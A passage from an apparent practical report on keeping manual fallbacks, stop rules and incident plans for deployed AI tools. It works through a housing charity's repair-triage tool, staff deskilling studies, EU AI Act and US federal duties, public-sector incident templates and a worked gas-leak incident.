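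The hospital's own review found no harm to patients, though some interviewees thought this was partly luck. A pathologist described a patient who received unnecessary treatment because staff, in the confusion, missed a check the computer normally made. The patient was unharmed, but the case shows why a deployer should list everything a tool does before planning to replace it. The charity's tool may also detect duplicate requests or missing addresses, and a person who only sorts messages into urgent and routine would leave those jobs undone.

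The hospital had no agreed plan for a crisis of this size and at first expected a short outage. Managers were slow to bring in more staff, who later relieved much of the pressure. A backlog can add to the work as well as delay it. Some samples from family doctors waited so long that they may have become unusable, which meant calling patients back for another test.

### Whether people keep the skill

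Senior doctors at the English hospital were largely unconcerned about losing routine blood tests, because they had trained when fewer were available. Junior doctors found working without them much harder. A fallback that depends on human judgement may weaken as experienced people leave, and possibly sooner.

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and AI software can mark suspected growths on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues in The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology. At four Polish centres, 19 experienced doctors began using such software for some examinations. The study covered only examinations done without the software, in the three months before and the three months after its introduction.

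Before, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%). Afterwards they did so in 145 of 648 (22.4%). The difference of 6 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5, and it remained after the researchers adjusted for other factors. But they did not randomly assign examinations to the two periods, so the patients may have differed in ways the adjustment missed, or detection may have been falling anyway.

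A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. They counted examinations in which the doctor found a growth of at least 5 millimetres:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
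|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjustment, neither group's performance changed significantly from beginning to end. A modest loss is still possible, because three of the less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

The two studies may both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI in other examinations, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that skill may dip while people use AI and recover after they stop. The dip matters more for a manual fallback, because staff on the first day of an outage were using the tool until the evening before, so they resemble the Polish doctors more than the Norwegian ones.

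Other studies suggest that doctors who use AI lose no skill, or even gain some. Pedersen and colleagues cite a study by Okumura and colleagues in which doctors' detection without AI held steady over three years, though the doctors may also have improved with experience in that time. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared six doctors and reports that those who had trained with AI performed better later. None of this research covers people who sort repair requests. The charity can test its own staff by having them sort a few old requests by hand before it introduces the tool and again every few months.

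### When the fallback has left the building

Shelby calls a fallback "fictional" if the organisation has let the manual process lapse. He recommends treating a fictional fallback as a serious finding in its own right, because the organisation depends completely on the tool even if its records list a fallback. His paper uses invented examples instead of measurements, but the hospital reports and the eating disorder charity's closed helpline support his argument.

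An organisation can quickly lose its manual fallback by cutting the staff who would do the work. In 2025 Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs because a new voice bot had reduced the number of calls. NDTV reports that the bank reversed the decision after the bot failed to handle calls properly. Ford has also brought back hundreds of experienced engineers to deal with quality problems that its automated systems missed.

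In a survey by the staffing firm Robert Half, 32% of US hiring managers said they had eliminated a job mainly because of AI and later hired someone for the same or a similar role. The firm benefits when companies hire, which is a reason for some caution about the figure. Rehiring can restore a service, but it takes weeks, which is too slow for an organisation that loses its tool on a Friday evening and needs people on Monday.

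Keeping a fallback costs money, and Shelby accepts that a tool of little importance needs only light precautions. If the charity's staff need ten minutes to sort a request by hand, including calls to tenants whose messages are unclear, sorting all 200 daily requests would take 33 hours, the work of more than four full-time employees. The charity cannot keep that many people in reserve, but it can train five existing staff and have each of them sort 12 requests by hand once a month. This takes only 120 hours a year, less than the tool saves in four days.

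The practice can also replace part of the weekly check. If the five sort a random sample of requests before seeing the tool's labels, their answers can be compared with those labels.

### How long five people can hold out

In an emergency, each of the five trained employees gives up two hours of other work a day and sorts 12 requests. Together they handle 60 of the day's 200, so 140 wait. If the charity decides that no more than 700 requests may wait at once, the fallback lasts:

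700 / (200 − 60) = 5 working days

More staff help slowly at first and then a great deal:

| Staff sorting by hand | Requests handled a day | Requests added to the backlog a day | Working days until 700 wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 60 | 140 | 5 |
| 8 | 96 | 104 | 6.7 |
| 12 | 144 | 56 | 12.5 |
| 15 | 180 | 20 | 35 |
| 17 | 204 | 0 | No limit |

The Fable 5 suspension covered 12 working days, so the charity would have needed 12 people, nearly a third of its staff, for two hours a day to get through it. The English hospital's experience suggests deciding in advance when to call on more people. For example, if the tool is still off at the end of the second day, seven more employees could start on the third. By then 280 requests would be waiting, and the backlog would grow by 56 a day, reaching 700 after another seven and a half days.

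The simple calculation slightly underestimates the backlog, because tenants who hear nothing will write again. If one in ten of those waiting did so each day, the backlog would be 650 after four days and pass 700 on the fifth. An automatic reply that explains the delay and gives a telephone number for emergencies should reduce these repeat messages.

Five days of capacity would be little comfort to a tenant whose report of a gas leak was among the 140 left waiting. The charity therefore needs a quick way to choose which 60 requests to handle first. A printed rule could read:

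1. Gas, or any smell that might be gas
2. Flooding, or water near electrical fittings
3. No heating
4. A broken lock on an outside door

One additional employee reads all 200 messages against this list. At 30 seconds each, this takes an hour and 40 minutes, which she could split between morning and afternoon. She immediately phones through any message about gas and passes the other matches to the five sorters. If the rule picks out about 60 requests, twice the 30 that the tool normally marks urgent, many will turn out to be less serious, but the staff can look at all of them the same day. The rule protects urgent cases without the tool because it is crude enough for a tired person to apply correctly.

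The list will still miss some urgent cases. A tenant who depends on an electric breathing machine may report only that a socket has stopped working, so the list should tell the reader to add anyone who seems to be in danger. On a freezing day, reports of broken heating might raise the total from 60 to 90, and 30 would have to wait. The charity should decide beforehand which of these households come first, such as those with babies or elderly people.

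The backlog remains when the tool returns. If the charity trusts the tool again, it can use the tool to sort the waiting requests. If it stopped the tool because of errors, it may prefer to finish them by hand. This takes about 12 working days at 60 requests a day, with the tool handling new ones.

### Running a drill

The charity has guessed the figures in this calculation, but it can measure them by switching the tool off on purpose. Scantlebury and colleagues recommend that hospitals deliberately take systems down to test their plans, and ONC advises testing staff on the procedure as well as training them. The first drill can last a morning, and later ones should last a full day.

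The manager tells the supplier and the repair contractor the date, but the staff know only the week. At ten o'clock the person with authority to stop the tool hides its labels from everyone who handles requests. The tool keeps running, and one employee who is not taking part in the drill can still see its labels. If the tool marks a request urgent and the staff have set it aside, she reads the message immediately and steps in if necessary. This protects tenants and provides examples of what the printed rule misses.

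The staff then work only with the paper forms, the telephone list and last night's copy of the records. ADLM, a professional body for laboratory medicine, advises keeping such procedures simple and consistent and giving each department a single contact. At the charity, one named person should speak to the contractor, so that two colleagues do not report the same leak. At the end of the day, staff enter the forms into the system, and a second person checks 50 of the entries against the paper.

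| What to measure | Planning figure | What to change if the result is worse |
|---|---|---|
| Time from switching off to the first request sorted by hand | 15 minutes | Where the forms and instructions are |
| Requests that each person sorts in two hours | 12 | The number of trained staff |
| Requests that the printed rule picks out | 60 of 200 | The wording of the rule |
| Urgent requests that the rule or the reader missed | None | The rule, or the reader's training |
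| Time from an urgent message to a call to the contractor | One hour | How often somebody reads new messages |
| Errors in 50 re-entered forms | One | The layout of the form |

If each person manages only nine requests instead of 12, the staff handle 45 a day and the fallback lasts four and a half days. If the staff miss none of 30 urgent requests in a full-day drill, their true miss rate could still be as high as one in ten, by the rule of three. After four such drills without a miss, that upper limit falls to one in 40.

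At least one drill should take place in a holiday week, when perhaps two of the five trained staff are away. The other three can sort 36 requests a day between them, but the rule picks out 60. The charity would then have to train at least two more people, or accept that some urgent requests will wait until the next day.

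## The EU AI Act and United States federal rules: what deployers must do

So far, the housing charity has chosen its own rules for stopping its tool, working without it and switching it back on. The EU AI Act will impose some rules of this kind on organisations that use "high-risk" AI, though not before December 2027. In the United States, a memorandum from the president's budget office requires similar precautions, but only from federal agencies.

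### Which tools the EU considers high-risk

The Act classifies two groups of AI systems as high-risk. The first is AI that serves as a safety component in products EU law already regulates, such as medical devices, if an outside body must assess the product. The second is AI for sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, including recruitment, education, credit scoring, migration and remote facial recognition.

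A tool with a listed use can fall outside the high-risk class if it performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task, or improves work that a person has already finished. Adding a human reviewer is not enough to exempt it, according to the European Commission's draft guidelines, as summarised in the law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight*. *High-risk AI systems*, guidance from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, adds that a listed tool is always high-risk if it profiles people, meaning it uses personal data to evaluate them automatically.

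The housing charity's tool would probably fall outside both groups even if the charity were in the EU. Nothing on the list closely matches sorting repair requests, but a gas leak put in the routine queue by mistake could kill somebody. A deployer should not assume that a tool is harmless just because the law does not classify it as high-risk.

### The deployer's duties

According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, an online edition of the law, deployers of high-risk systems must follow the supplier's instructions, monitor how the system works, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers who control the input data must also make sure it is relevant and sufficiently representative.

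The article does not specify whether "authority" covers switching off the whole system or only overruling a single output. Gaube and colleagues observe that proposals for human oversight typically do not define what it involves, and that oversight works only if an organisation explicitly assigns it. A deployer should name the person who has authority to stop the system, even though the Act does not require this.

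The Act distinguishes between a risk and a serious incident:

| What the deployer has found | Whom it must tell | Must it suspend the system? |
|---|---|---|
| Reason to believe that using the system as instructed may present a risk | The supplier or distributor, and the market surveillance authority, without undue delay | Yes |
| A serious incident | The supplier first, immediately; then the importer or distributor, and the market surveillance authorities | Only if the system may still present a risk |

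If the deployer cannot reach the supplier after a serious incident, the deployer takes over the supplier's duty to report it to the market surveillance authority, a national regulator that can investigate products and order them off the market. Under Article 73, the supplier normally has up to 15 days to report, or 10 if somebody has died.

It makes sense to tell the supplier first because other customers may have the same fault, but the regulator also needs to know. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes incident reporting as an early warning system. A regulator that hears from 20 employers can recognise a pattern that each employer may see only as a single odd result.

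The duty to suspend depends on what counts as a "risk". DATUREX's *Art. 79 AI Act*, a copy of the law on a data protection firm's website, defines the term to cover risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The definition takes its threshold from EU product law, under which the potential harm must exceed what is reasonable and acceptable for the product's intended purpose. Two careful managers could disagree about whether the same 5% error rate meets that test. The definition also refers to use according to the instructions, so a deployer whose staff misuse a system could argue that it has no duty to suspend.

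According to *EU AI Act unpacked 30*, a briefing by the law firm Freshfields, a serious incident is a malfunction or event that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU rules protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Unlawful discrimination can therefore be a serious incident even if nobody is physically hurt.

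Deployers must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, but only those under their control. When the tool runs on the supplier's computers, the supplier may hold all the logs. A deployer should find out before an incident which logs it can obtain and how quickly.

Most public bodies must also register their use of listed systems in an EU database, and they may not use a system that its supplier has failed to register. Before first using most listed systems, public bodies and private providers of public services must assess the effects on fundamental rights. According to Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, which reproduces the amended law, this assessment must describe what the deployer will do if the risks materialise, including its internal governance and complaint procedures. This is the closest the Act comes to requiring a fallback plan, but it does not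 require the deployer to keep enough staff to carry one out.

### The stop button that suppliers must provide

Deployers cannot do much of this unless the supplier has designed the system for it. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires suppliers to deliver high-risk systems in a form that lets overseers understand the systems' limits, notice malfunctions and stay aware of automation bias. Overseers must also be able to ignore or reverse an output, and to interrupt the system through a "stop" button or similar procedure that halts it "in a safe state".

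The Act does not define a safe state for each kind of system. If a recruitment tool stops halfway through a list and leaves the unranked applicants marked "rejected", stopping it has not made the employer's process safe. Before buying such a tool, the employer should ask the supplier to stop it during a test and show what happens to the applications it has not yet ranked.

A supplier can build an oversight measure into the system or describe one for the deployer to carry out. The deployer may therefore receive written instructions to have a qualified person check the results, which are much less useful than software that holds each rejection until someone has checked it.

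For remote facial recognition, at least two competent people must separately verify an identification before the deployer acts on it. EU or national law can exempt police, migration and asylum authorities from this requirement.

The Act is much clearer about stopping when a regulator makes the decision, because nobody has to judge whether the error rate is acceptable. In an emergency, police and civil protection services can start using a high-risk system before they have authorisation. If the regulator refuses authorisation, they must stop at once and discard all outputs, according to Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the amended law.

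### The new dates and the weaker training duty

The EU postponed these duties by amending the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026. The Omnibus, formally *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), cites late technical standards and delays in setting up national regulators. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Articles 14 and 26 follow the same timetable.

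Some systems will remain exempt for longer. If a supplier put a system on the market before the relevant date, the high-risk rules apply only once its design changes significantly. The exemption depends on when the supplier first sold that model, not on when a particular customer bought it. An employer could therefore buy a recruitment tool in 2029 and have no duties under Article 26, provided the supplier first sold it in 2027 before the deadline and has not significantly changed its design since. An employer that cannot inspect the tool would have to take the supplier's word for this. Suppliers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

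The Omnibus also weakened the duty to promote AI literacy, which already applies and covers all AI systems, not only high-risk ones. The original text required suppliers and deployers to take measures to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. They must now take measures "to support the development of AI literacy" and do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. The stated reason is the burden on smaller firms. A short general course may now satisfy the literacy duty without preparing anyone to oversee a recruitment tool, but a separate requirement still obliges overseers of high-risk systems to have the necessary training.

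Another change lets deployers process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, if this is strictly necessary to detect bias that could harm people and no other data would do. The conditions are strict, and one prohibits giving other parties access to the data. A small employer may therefore be unable to send the data to its supplier for analysis, and may have no one on staff who can analyse it.

### The US memorandum for federal agencies

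The United States has no equivalent law for deployers in general. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), an article on the legal power to halt dangerous systems, finds that Congress has not created a federal regime for stopping AI. State AI laws require reporting, assessment or disclosure, but do not give anyone the power to interrupt a running system. Individual companies can face stricter conditions, as Rite Aid does under its settlement with the Federal Trade Commission.

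Federal agencies follow a memorandum known as M-25-21, which the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued in April 2025. It covers "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on matters such as civil rights, safety or access to employment. The memorandum gave agencies a year to put a set of minimum practices in place:

- They test the tool before use, assess its likely effects and monitor it afterwards.
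- They train the people who operate it and provide suitable human oversight.
- Where practicable, they make sure the tool has a fail-safe that reduces the risk of significant harm.
- They give people affected by a decision timely human review and, where appropriate, an appeal.

If an agency cannot see the code, model or data, it has to test the tool another way, such as by submitting queries and observing the answers. Any deployer can do the same, and the housing charity's ten invented repair requests are a small-scale example.

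An agency must stop using high-impact AI that does not meet the minimum practices, unless its chief AI officer grants a waiver. The officer must explain in writing why following a practice would increase the overall risk or seriously obstruct critical work, and the agency reports its waivers to OMB. This lets an agency keep a useful tool running while it fixes its paperwork. But the officer who grants the waiver works for the agency that wants to use the tool, so an outside reviewer might decide differently.

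### A bought tool that ranks job applicants

Suppose an employer uses a tool it bought to rank 400 applications for a job, and recruiters read only the top 20. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) describes how such tools work. The software extracts information from each CV, converts the text into numbers, compares the result with the job description and produces a shortlist, from which people make the final choice. Extracting the information is difficult because CV layouts vary so much.

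One recruiter finds a well-qualified applicant in 310th place. The tool has misread her CV, which has two columns, and missed ten years of experience. What the employer must do depends on which rules apply:

| Question | EU employer, once the Act applies | US federal agency |
|---|---|---|
| Do the rules cover the tool? | Yes, as a recruitment system | Yes, if the ranking is a principal basis for hiring decisions |
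| When must use stop? | When normal use may present a risk beyond what is reasonable and acceptable | When the tool fails the minimum practices and has no waiver |
| What can the applicant expect? | To learn that the employer uses the tool, and in some cases to receive an explanation | Human review and, where appropriate, an appeal |
| What error rate forces a stop? | None set | None set |
| Who must be ready to read applications by hand? | The employer decides | The agency decides |

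The EU rules will almost certainly cover the tool. The European Commission's *Employment* page lists a job matching and ranking tool as an example of a high-risk system. In a similar example, the Commission reasons that the exceptions do not apply to a tool if its recommendations directly affect which candidates employers see.

The EU employer still has to decide whether one misread CV is a reason to suspend the tool. If the fault affects applicants at random, it is unfair but may not threaten anyone's fundamental rights. If an employment service for disabled people gives its clients a two-column CV template, the same fault could amount to discrimination. The employer would then have to suspend the tool, inform the supplier and the regulator, and consider whether it has found a serious incident. The employer probably won't know who uses the template until it investigates, so it should stop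 relying on the ranking in the meantime.

The US agency, by contrast, might have completed every required test and assessment before anyone noticed the misread CV. Its monitoring should pick up the fault, but the memorandum does not specify how many misread CVs make the tool unfit for use. An applicant can ask for a human review, but she may not suspect that anything went wrong.

Either employer could look for further mistakes by reading 50 randomly chosen applications from the 380 that nobody has read. If one in 20 of those 380 applicants deserved a place on the shortlist, the sample would have a more than 90% chance of including at least one of them. The employer should decide beforehand how many such applicants would make it stop using the tool. Reading all 400 applications by hand would take about 33 hours at five minutes each, so the employer also needs to know who could spare that time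 before the vacancy closes.

The supplier may be unable to explain the error. Punzi and colleagues examine recruitment tools that rely on another company's general-purpose model, and warn that the supplier may not get the technical information it needs to show that its tool complies with the Act. The employer may then struggle to oversee the tool. Punzi and colleagues also say that the Act gives suppliers detailed obligations but limited practical guidance. The Commission must issue guidelines on Article 26 that pay particular attention to the needs of small firms and local public authorities, and these may eventually help.

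### Who should set the stopping point

There are good reasons to let deployers choose their own limits. No single error rate suits every tool. Cochrane's 80% minimum for finding relevant papers would be far too low for a tool that has to find gas leaks. A legal limit would also depend on how errors are counted, and a deployer that wanted to keep its tool could define errors narrowly. Stopping a tool also means losing its benefits, such as accurate sepsis alerts.

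Article 26 of the EU AI Act leaves deployers free to organise their own resources when they carry out the supplier's oversight measures. A small employer might need one trained recruiter, while a large agency might need a team on call at weekends. A single requirement for reserve staff would be too heavy for the employer or too light for the agency.

These arguments count against setting a numerical limit in law, but the law could still require each deployer of a high-risk system to write down its own stop rule, name the person who can apply it and record every time the tool crosses the limit. An inspector could then check whether the deployer had followed its rule without having to decide what error rate is right for every tool. Some deployers would choose a very lenient limit, but they would have to defend it after an incident.

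Perez goes further and argues that the law must treat stopping as an institutional practice, not just a technical feature. He asks what people can interrupt, who may stop it, what evidence justifies a stop and whose knowledge counts. To show why a button is not enough, he describes an accident at a Boston-area station in February 2026. A man's clothing caught in an escalator, and for more than 20 minutes riders passed him without pressing the marked stop button, which any of them could have used. The man died ten days later. An employer whose recruiters all have a "stop" button on their screens may have the same problem if none of them thinks it is her job to press it.

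Perez also tested his argument on about 1,400 reported incidents of harm from AI. Two language models from different companies coded the incidents independently, under a protocol he had fixed in advance. In roughly 80% of the 1,213 incidents he retained, nobody stopped the system. The missing element was mostly legal or institutional for informational, economic and societal harms where a stop had been possible, and mostly technical for physical harms and AI agents. The two models may make the same mistakes. The collection would also leave out any tool that staff stopped before it caused harm, so the 80% is not the share of all faulty tools that keep running.

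His survey of 40 AI governance instruments in the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam found binding requirements to stop in only seven. None fully explained how to coordinate a stop, what evidence to preserve or when operation could resume. He proposes three legal changes to ensure that somebody can stop a dangerous system:

- a duty to maintain the ability to stop an AI agent at every point where somebody could halt it;
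- emergency powers to order an interruption at the level of the underlying infrastructure;
- an enforceable right for regulators and independent evaluators to see the evidence on which a stop must rest.

Because a stop can itself fail, he also wants safeguards such as fallbacks that do not depend on AI.

These proposals mainly concern AI agents, which can keep acting elsewhere after someone stops one part. For an agent that orders repairs, the housing charity, the supplier and the company running the model might each have to be able to cut off its access. The proposals would do less for an employer with a faulty ranking tool, because the employer can stop using the ranking.

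The lack of rules on restarting AI matters to both. Perez describes the staged return of Fable 5 as a structured reopening, a step that current rules on stopping AI barely cover. An employer could require something similar by having the repaired tool rank the same 400 applications again. Before relying on the new ranking, recruiters would check that the tool had read every two-column CV correctly, then read a fresh random sample of the applications it ranked below the top 20.

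## Public-sector incident plans: a complete plan for a small organisation

Neither the EU AI Act nor the US memorandum sets out what a deployer should do, hour by hour, after finding a serious error. Several public bodies have published templates that cover part of this. The most detailed comes from Virginia, whose Office of Data Governance and Analytics (ODGA) wrote it for state agencies. The GovAI Coalition, a network of US public agencies run from the City of San José, offers an incident plan, a policy and a handbook. These templates are written for organisations with more staff than a small charity has, but the housing charity can use many of their rules.

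### What counts as an incident

Virginia ODGA's *AI Incident Response Playbook Template* defines an AI incident broadly, as anything that makes a system less secure or less accurate, stops it from working properly or puts it in breach of the rules, as well as any use of AI to process personal information without authorisation. Agencies should also use the plan when output quality drops below an accuracy threshold they have set. Checking a sample of outputs can therefore trigger the response before anyone is harmed.

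The coalition's template, the City of San José's *AI Incident Response Plan*, instead defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm, however minor. The response team should lean towards finding harm if there is a plausible argument for it. But "near harm" covers only cases where something other than a deliberate safeguard prevented the harm. A mistake by the tool would therefore be a near harm if a neighbour smelled gas and rang the charity, but not if the weekly check of 50 labels caught it. The charity should count an error however it is discovered.

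In-Q-Tel, a non-profit that invests in technology for US intelligence agencies, includes potential harm in its definition of an incident. According to *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (Brennen, 2026), a set of slides on In-Q-Tel's advice, 95% of 169 publicly reported incidents between 1988 and 2021 involved no attacker. These incidents predate today's chatbots, but the figure is a reason for caution about the GovAI Coalition's *AI Governance Starter Guide*, which gives the incident plan to whoever handles cybersecurity. That person knows how to preserve evidence but may look for an intruder when the tool has misread a message.

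The UK government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026), published on 8 September, advises teams to prepare ways of bypassing or deactivating a tool, to review regularly which thresholds should trigger them, and to arrange backup systems, but it does not define an incident. Its impact scale would be a poor threshold for the charity because it grades effects on service users by delays, complaints, costs and loss of trust, but not by injury. A gas leak report left in the wrong queue for three hours would score as a minor delay.

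### The first hours

Virginia's playbook sets a deadline for each step. Any employee who suspects an incident reports it immediately to the "AI system owner", the person responsible for the tool. Within an hour, the owner should if possible stop a system that is causing material harm, save the evidence and grade the severity. Within four hours, the owner meets data governance, IT security and legal staff to work out how many people are affected and contain the problem. Affected people are generally told within 48 hours. The agency then has five business days to investigate, ten to correct the damage and 20 to review its response.

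The playbook relies heavily on the system owner, who receives the report, grades it and decides whether to stop the tool. An owner who chose the tool may be slow to call its failure critical. The grades are also hard to apply. In one of the playbook's examples, a fraud detection tool wrongly flags 50 benefit applications and delays them. The playbook grades this as Level 2, although its table seems to place significantly inaccurate automated decisions about benefits at Level 1. A manager with a tenant on the phone will find such distinctions even harder to make, so the charity's plan gives a concrete example for each level.

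The City of San José template has three risk levels but no deadlines in hours. It mentions pausing the affected system in the same step as finding the root cause, after a separate containment stage. According to Brennen, finding the cause can take weeks. Staff who wait for it leave the tool running, so In-Q-Tel recommends that every AI system have a short-term containment plan before anyone uses it. This plan tells staff what to do with the tool between discovering a problem and finding its cause.

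The charity's containment plan, which fits on a card, is to hide the tool's labels and send every request to a person. If the supplier can arrange it, the tool keeps running in the background so that staff can compare its labels with their own.

### The staff these plans assume

Virginia's plan names eight roles, including a data scientist who examines the model's behaviour and training data. The charity would need its supplier to carry out some of the plan's containment steps, such as returning to an earlier version of the model. The GovAI Coalition guide calls for five people: one each for cybersecurity, legal matters, purchasing and technology, and an "AI expert", who does not have to be an expert yet.

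The coalition's other documents contain questions that a manager without technical knowledge can answer. Digital Government Hub's *AI Governance Handbook* asks who has the authority to stop or limit the system, and how the agency would provide the service without it. Digital Government Hub's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* lets an agency's executive office order a department to stop using a tool. If a tool is no longer useful but stopping it abruptly would significantly disrupt services, the policy calls for a gradual phase-out. This suits a tool that is poor value for money, but it would prolong the danger from a tool that misses gas leaks.

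### Adoption without published tests

According to slides from the City of San José, the coalition met its goal of having 100 agencies adopt some part of its templates. San José adopted the incident plan. Its *AI Incident Response Plan* (2024) assigns the city's privacy officer to receive reports and requires a tabletop exercise, in which staff talk through an invented incident, at least once a year. The plan does not include results from any exercise.

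In-Q-Tel runs 60-minute exercises of this kind, including one about a data scientist who finds bias in a tool for detecting faked videos. Brennen reports no measurements of whether participants respond better afterwards. Virginia's playbook works through four scenarios but gives no example of its use in a real incident.

National guidance is no more developed. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), a set of slides from May 2026 by the US standards institute NIST, listed recommendations on AI misuse and malfunction as work the institute planned to start. Raunak and Cihon also asked whether existing guidance was sufficient. The templates are expert advice, with no published evidence that they work, and hospital staff often failed to carry out written outage procedures.

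The charity can test its plan at almost no cost before running a drill. IAPP's *AI incident response plans*, an article from an association of privacy professionals, lists questions that employees should be able to answer, including what counts as an incident, whom to notify and who can decide to stop. The charity can ask three employees these questions separately, and if they name three different people, the plan has a fault.

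### The charity's plan

The tenant services manager receives all concerns about the tool, and the finance manager is her deputy. Neither of them chose the tool or manages its contract. The head of repairs, who owns the tool, manages the contract. The duty manager, a role that senior staff take in turns to cover evenings and weekends, has the authority to stop the tool. Anyone who does not want to raise a concern with these managers can take it to a trustee. The printed plan gives the name and telephone number of each of these people.

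| Level | Example | Who receives it | Time limit | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Error | A dripping tap marked urgent | The receiver, through a log she reads every Friday | Same day for the log entry | Correct the label and record it |
| 2. Concern | A flooded kitchen marked routine, or 12 corrected labels in a day | The receiver or her deputy | One hour to respond; a decision the same day | Help the tenant, check similar requests, then keep, restrict or stop the tool |
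| 3. Failure | Four wrong labels in the weekly check of 50 | The duty manager and the receiver | One hour | Stop the tool, sort by hand and search for other people affected |
| 4. Danger | A gas leak marked routine | The duty manager, once the person who noticed has called for help | Help at once; tool off within 15 minutes | Get the tenant to safety, then do everything at level 3 |

Anyone unsure between two levels picks the higher one. The coalition's handbook gives the same advice for rating a tool's risk before purchase.

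The next table contains the remaining rules. Those marked "new" are proposals that appear in none of the templates.

| Part of the plan | Rule | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| What to report | Any wrong label or sudden change in the tool, whether or not it did harm | Virginia ODGA, simplified |
| Receiver | One named person | City of San José; the named deputy is new |
| Channel for tenants | Each acknowledgement gives the label and a staffed telephone number | City of San José accepts residents' reports by email; the rest is new |
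| Channel around the owner | Staff and tenants can report to the trustee in confidence | *AI Risk Management Toolkit*; the choice of a trustee is new |
| Stopping | The duty manager can switch the tool off without asking anyone | New; Virginia ODGA leaves this to the tool's owner |
| Evidence | Save the input, output, time and version before correcting anything | Virginia ODGA; saving before correcting is new |
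| Search | Read every open request marked routine, starting with likely dangers | New; Virginia ODGA asks how many people are affected but not how to find them |
| Notices | Phone anyone in danger at once; write to everyone affected within 48 hours | Virginia ODGA; the phone call is new |
| Restart | The charity tests the tool and approves its return | City of San José; the tests and signatures below are new |
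| Review and practice | Review each stop within 20 working days; hold a tabletop exercise every year | Virginia ODGA and City of San José |

The assistant saves the evidence first because correcting a label may overwrite it. She takes a screenshot of the tenant's full message and the tool's label, and notes the time of each. If the screen doesn't show a version number, she writes "unknown" and the receiver asks the supplier. Virginia ODGA's *AI Incident Response Plan Form* has separate boxes for when an incident happened and when somebody discovered it. The gap between the two is how long the charity's checks took to find the fault.

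The trustee does not investigate a dangerous fault herself. She phones the duty manager, who can stop the tool without learning who reported it.

A notice to a tenant should be short. Virginia's checklist includes a plain-language account of what happened, what the agency is doing about it and whom to contact. The charity should add the new repair date and anything the tenant needs to do before then. Any legal duty to inform a regulator is separate and may have a shorter deadline.

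### A gas leak marked routine

At 9:12 on a Tuesday, a tenant writes that she smells rotten eggs near her cooker. The tool marks the message as routine. The automatic acknowledgement she receives includes that rating and a number to call if it seems wrong. She calls at 9:20.

The repairs assistant who answers recognises a possible gas leak. She tells the tenant to leave the flat without touching any switches and calls the gas emergency service. At 9:25 she phones the duty manager, who hides the tool's labels from staff by 9:30. The assistant then saves the evidence. They do all this before anyone asks why the tool made the mistake.

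By 10:00 a colleague has searched the open routine requests for words such as "gas", "smell", "eggs", "alarm" and "headache". One result, from the previous Friday, describes a smell in a stairwell. The duty manager has someone call the gas service to that address too. Meanwhile, the receiver phones the supplier to ask which version sorted the two messages and what has changed in the past month. She also tells the supplier to keep its logs.

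A word search finds only the words that someone thought to include, so four employees start reading the remaining routine requests at 10:15. If the tool marks 170 requests a day as routine and each stays open for ten working days, there are about 1,700 to read. At 30 seconds each, this takes four people just over three and a half hours. Shortly before 2 pm, one of them finds a message about a boiler flame that has turned yellow, a possible sign of carbon monoxide. That tenant also gets an immediate call.

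The receiver, the duty manager and the head of repairs meet at 1 pm, within Virginia's four-hour limit. They agree to keep the tool off until it passes the restart tests. The five trained employees have started sorting requests by hand, at their limit of 60 a day, and another colleague reads all new messages for signs of danger. By the evening about 140 less urgent requests are waiting, and an automatic reply tells the tenants who sent them to expect a delay.

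The day has taken about 26 hours of staff time: ten for sorting, nearly two for reading new messages and 14 for the search. On Wednesday the receiver writes to the three tenants. The weekly set of test messages had missed the fault because its only message about a leak contained the word "gas", so the head of repairs adds one that says "rotten eggs".

If the tenant had called at 8 pm, the call would have gone to the duty manager at home. She could have stopped the tool and run the word search herself, but she would have needed colleagues for a full search. The charity should decide beforehand whom she can call, because the message about the boiler should not wait until morning.

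### Restart conditions

On Thursday the supplier reports that it has fixed a fault in an update from the previous week. By the end of the day, 420 requests are waiting, so everyone has a reason to believe it. The tool returns only when the charity can answer yes to all of these:

1. Has the supplier stated in writing what it found and changed, or that it found no cause?
2. Does the tool correctly label the three messages it got wrong, and 30 new messages about dangers that staff have written in tenants' everyday language?
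3. Do staff find no more than three wrong labels in 100 requests, picked at random from those received since the stop?
4. Have staff finished the search and contacted everyone affected?
5. Have the receiver and the charity's director both signed?

Neither the supplier nor the head of repairs can sign. The *AI Risk Management Toolkit* recommends that people independent of an AI project test it, partly to counter the sunk cost fallacy, the tendency to keep going with something because you have already invested in it.

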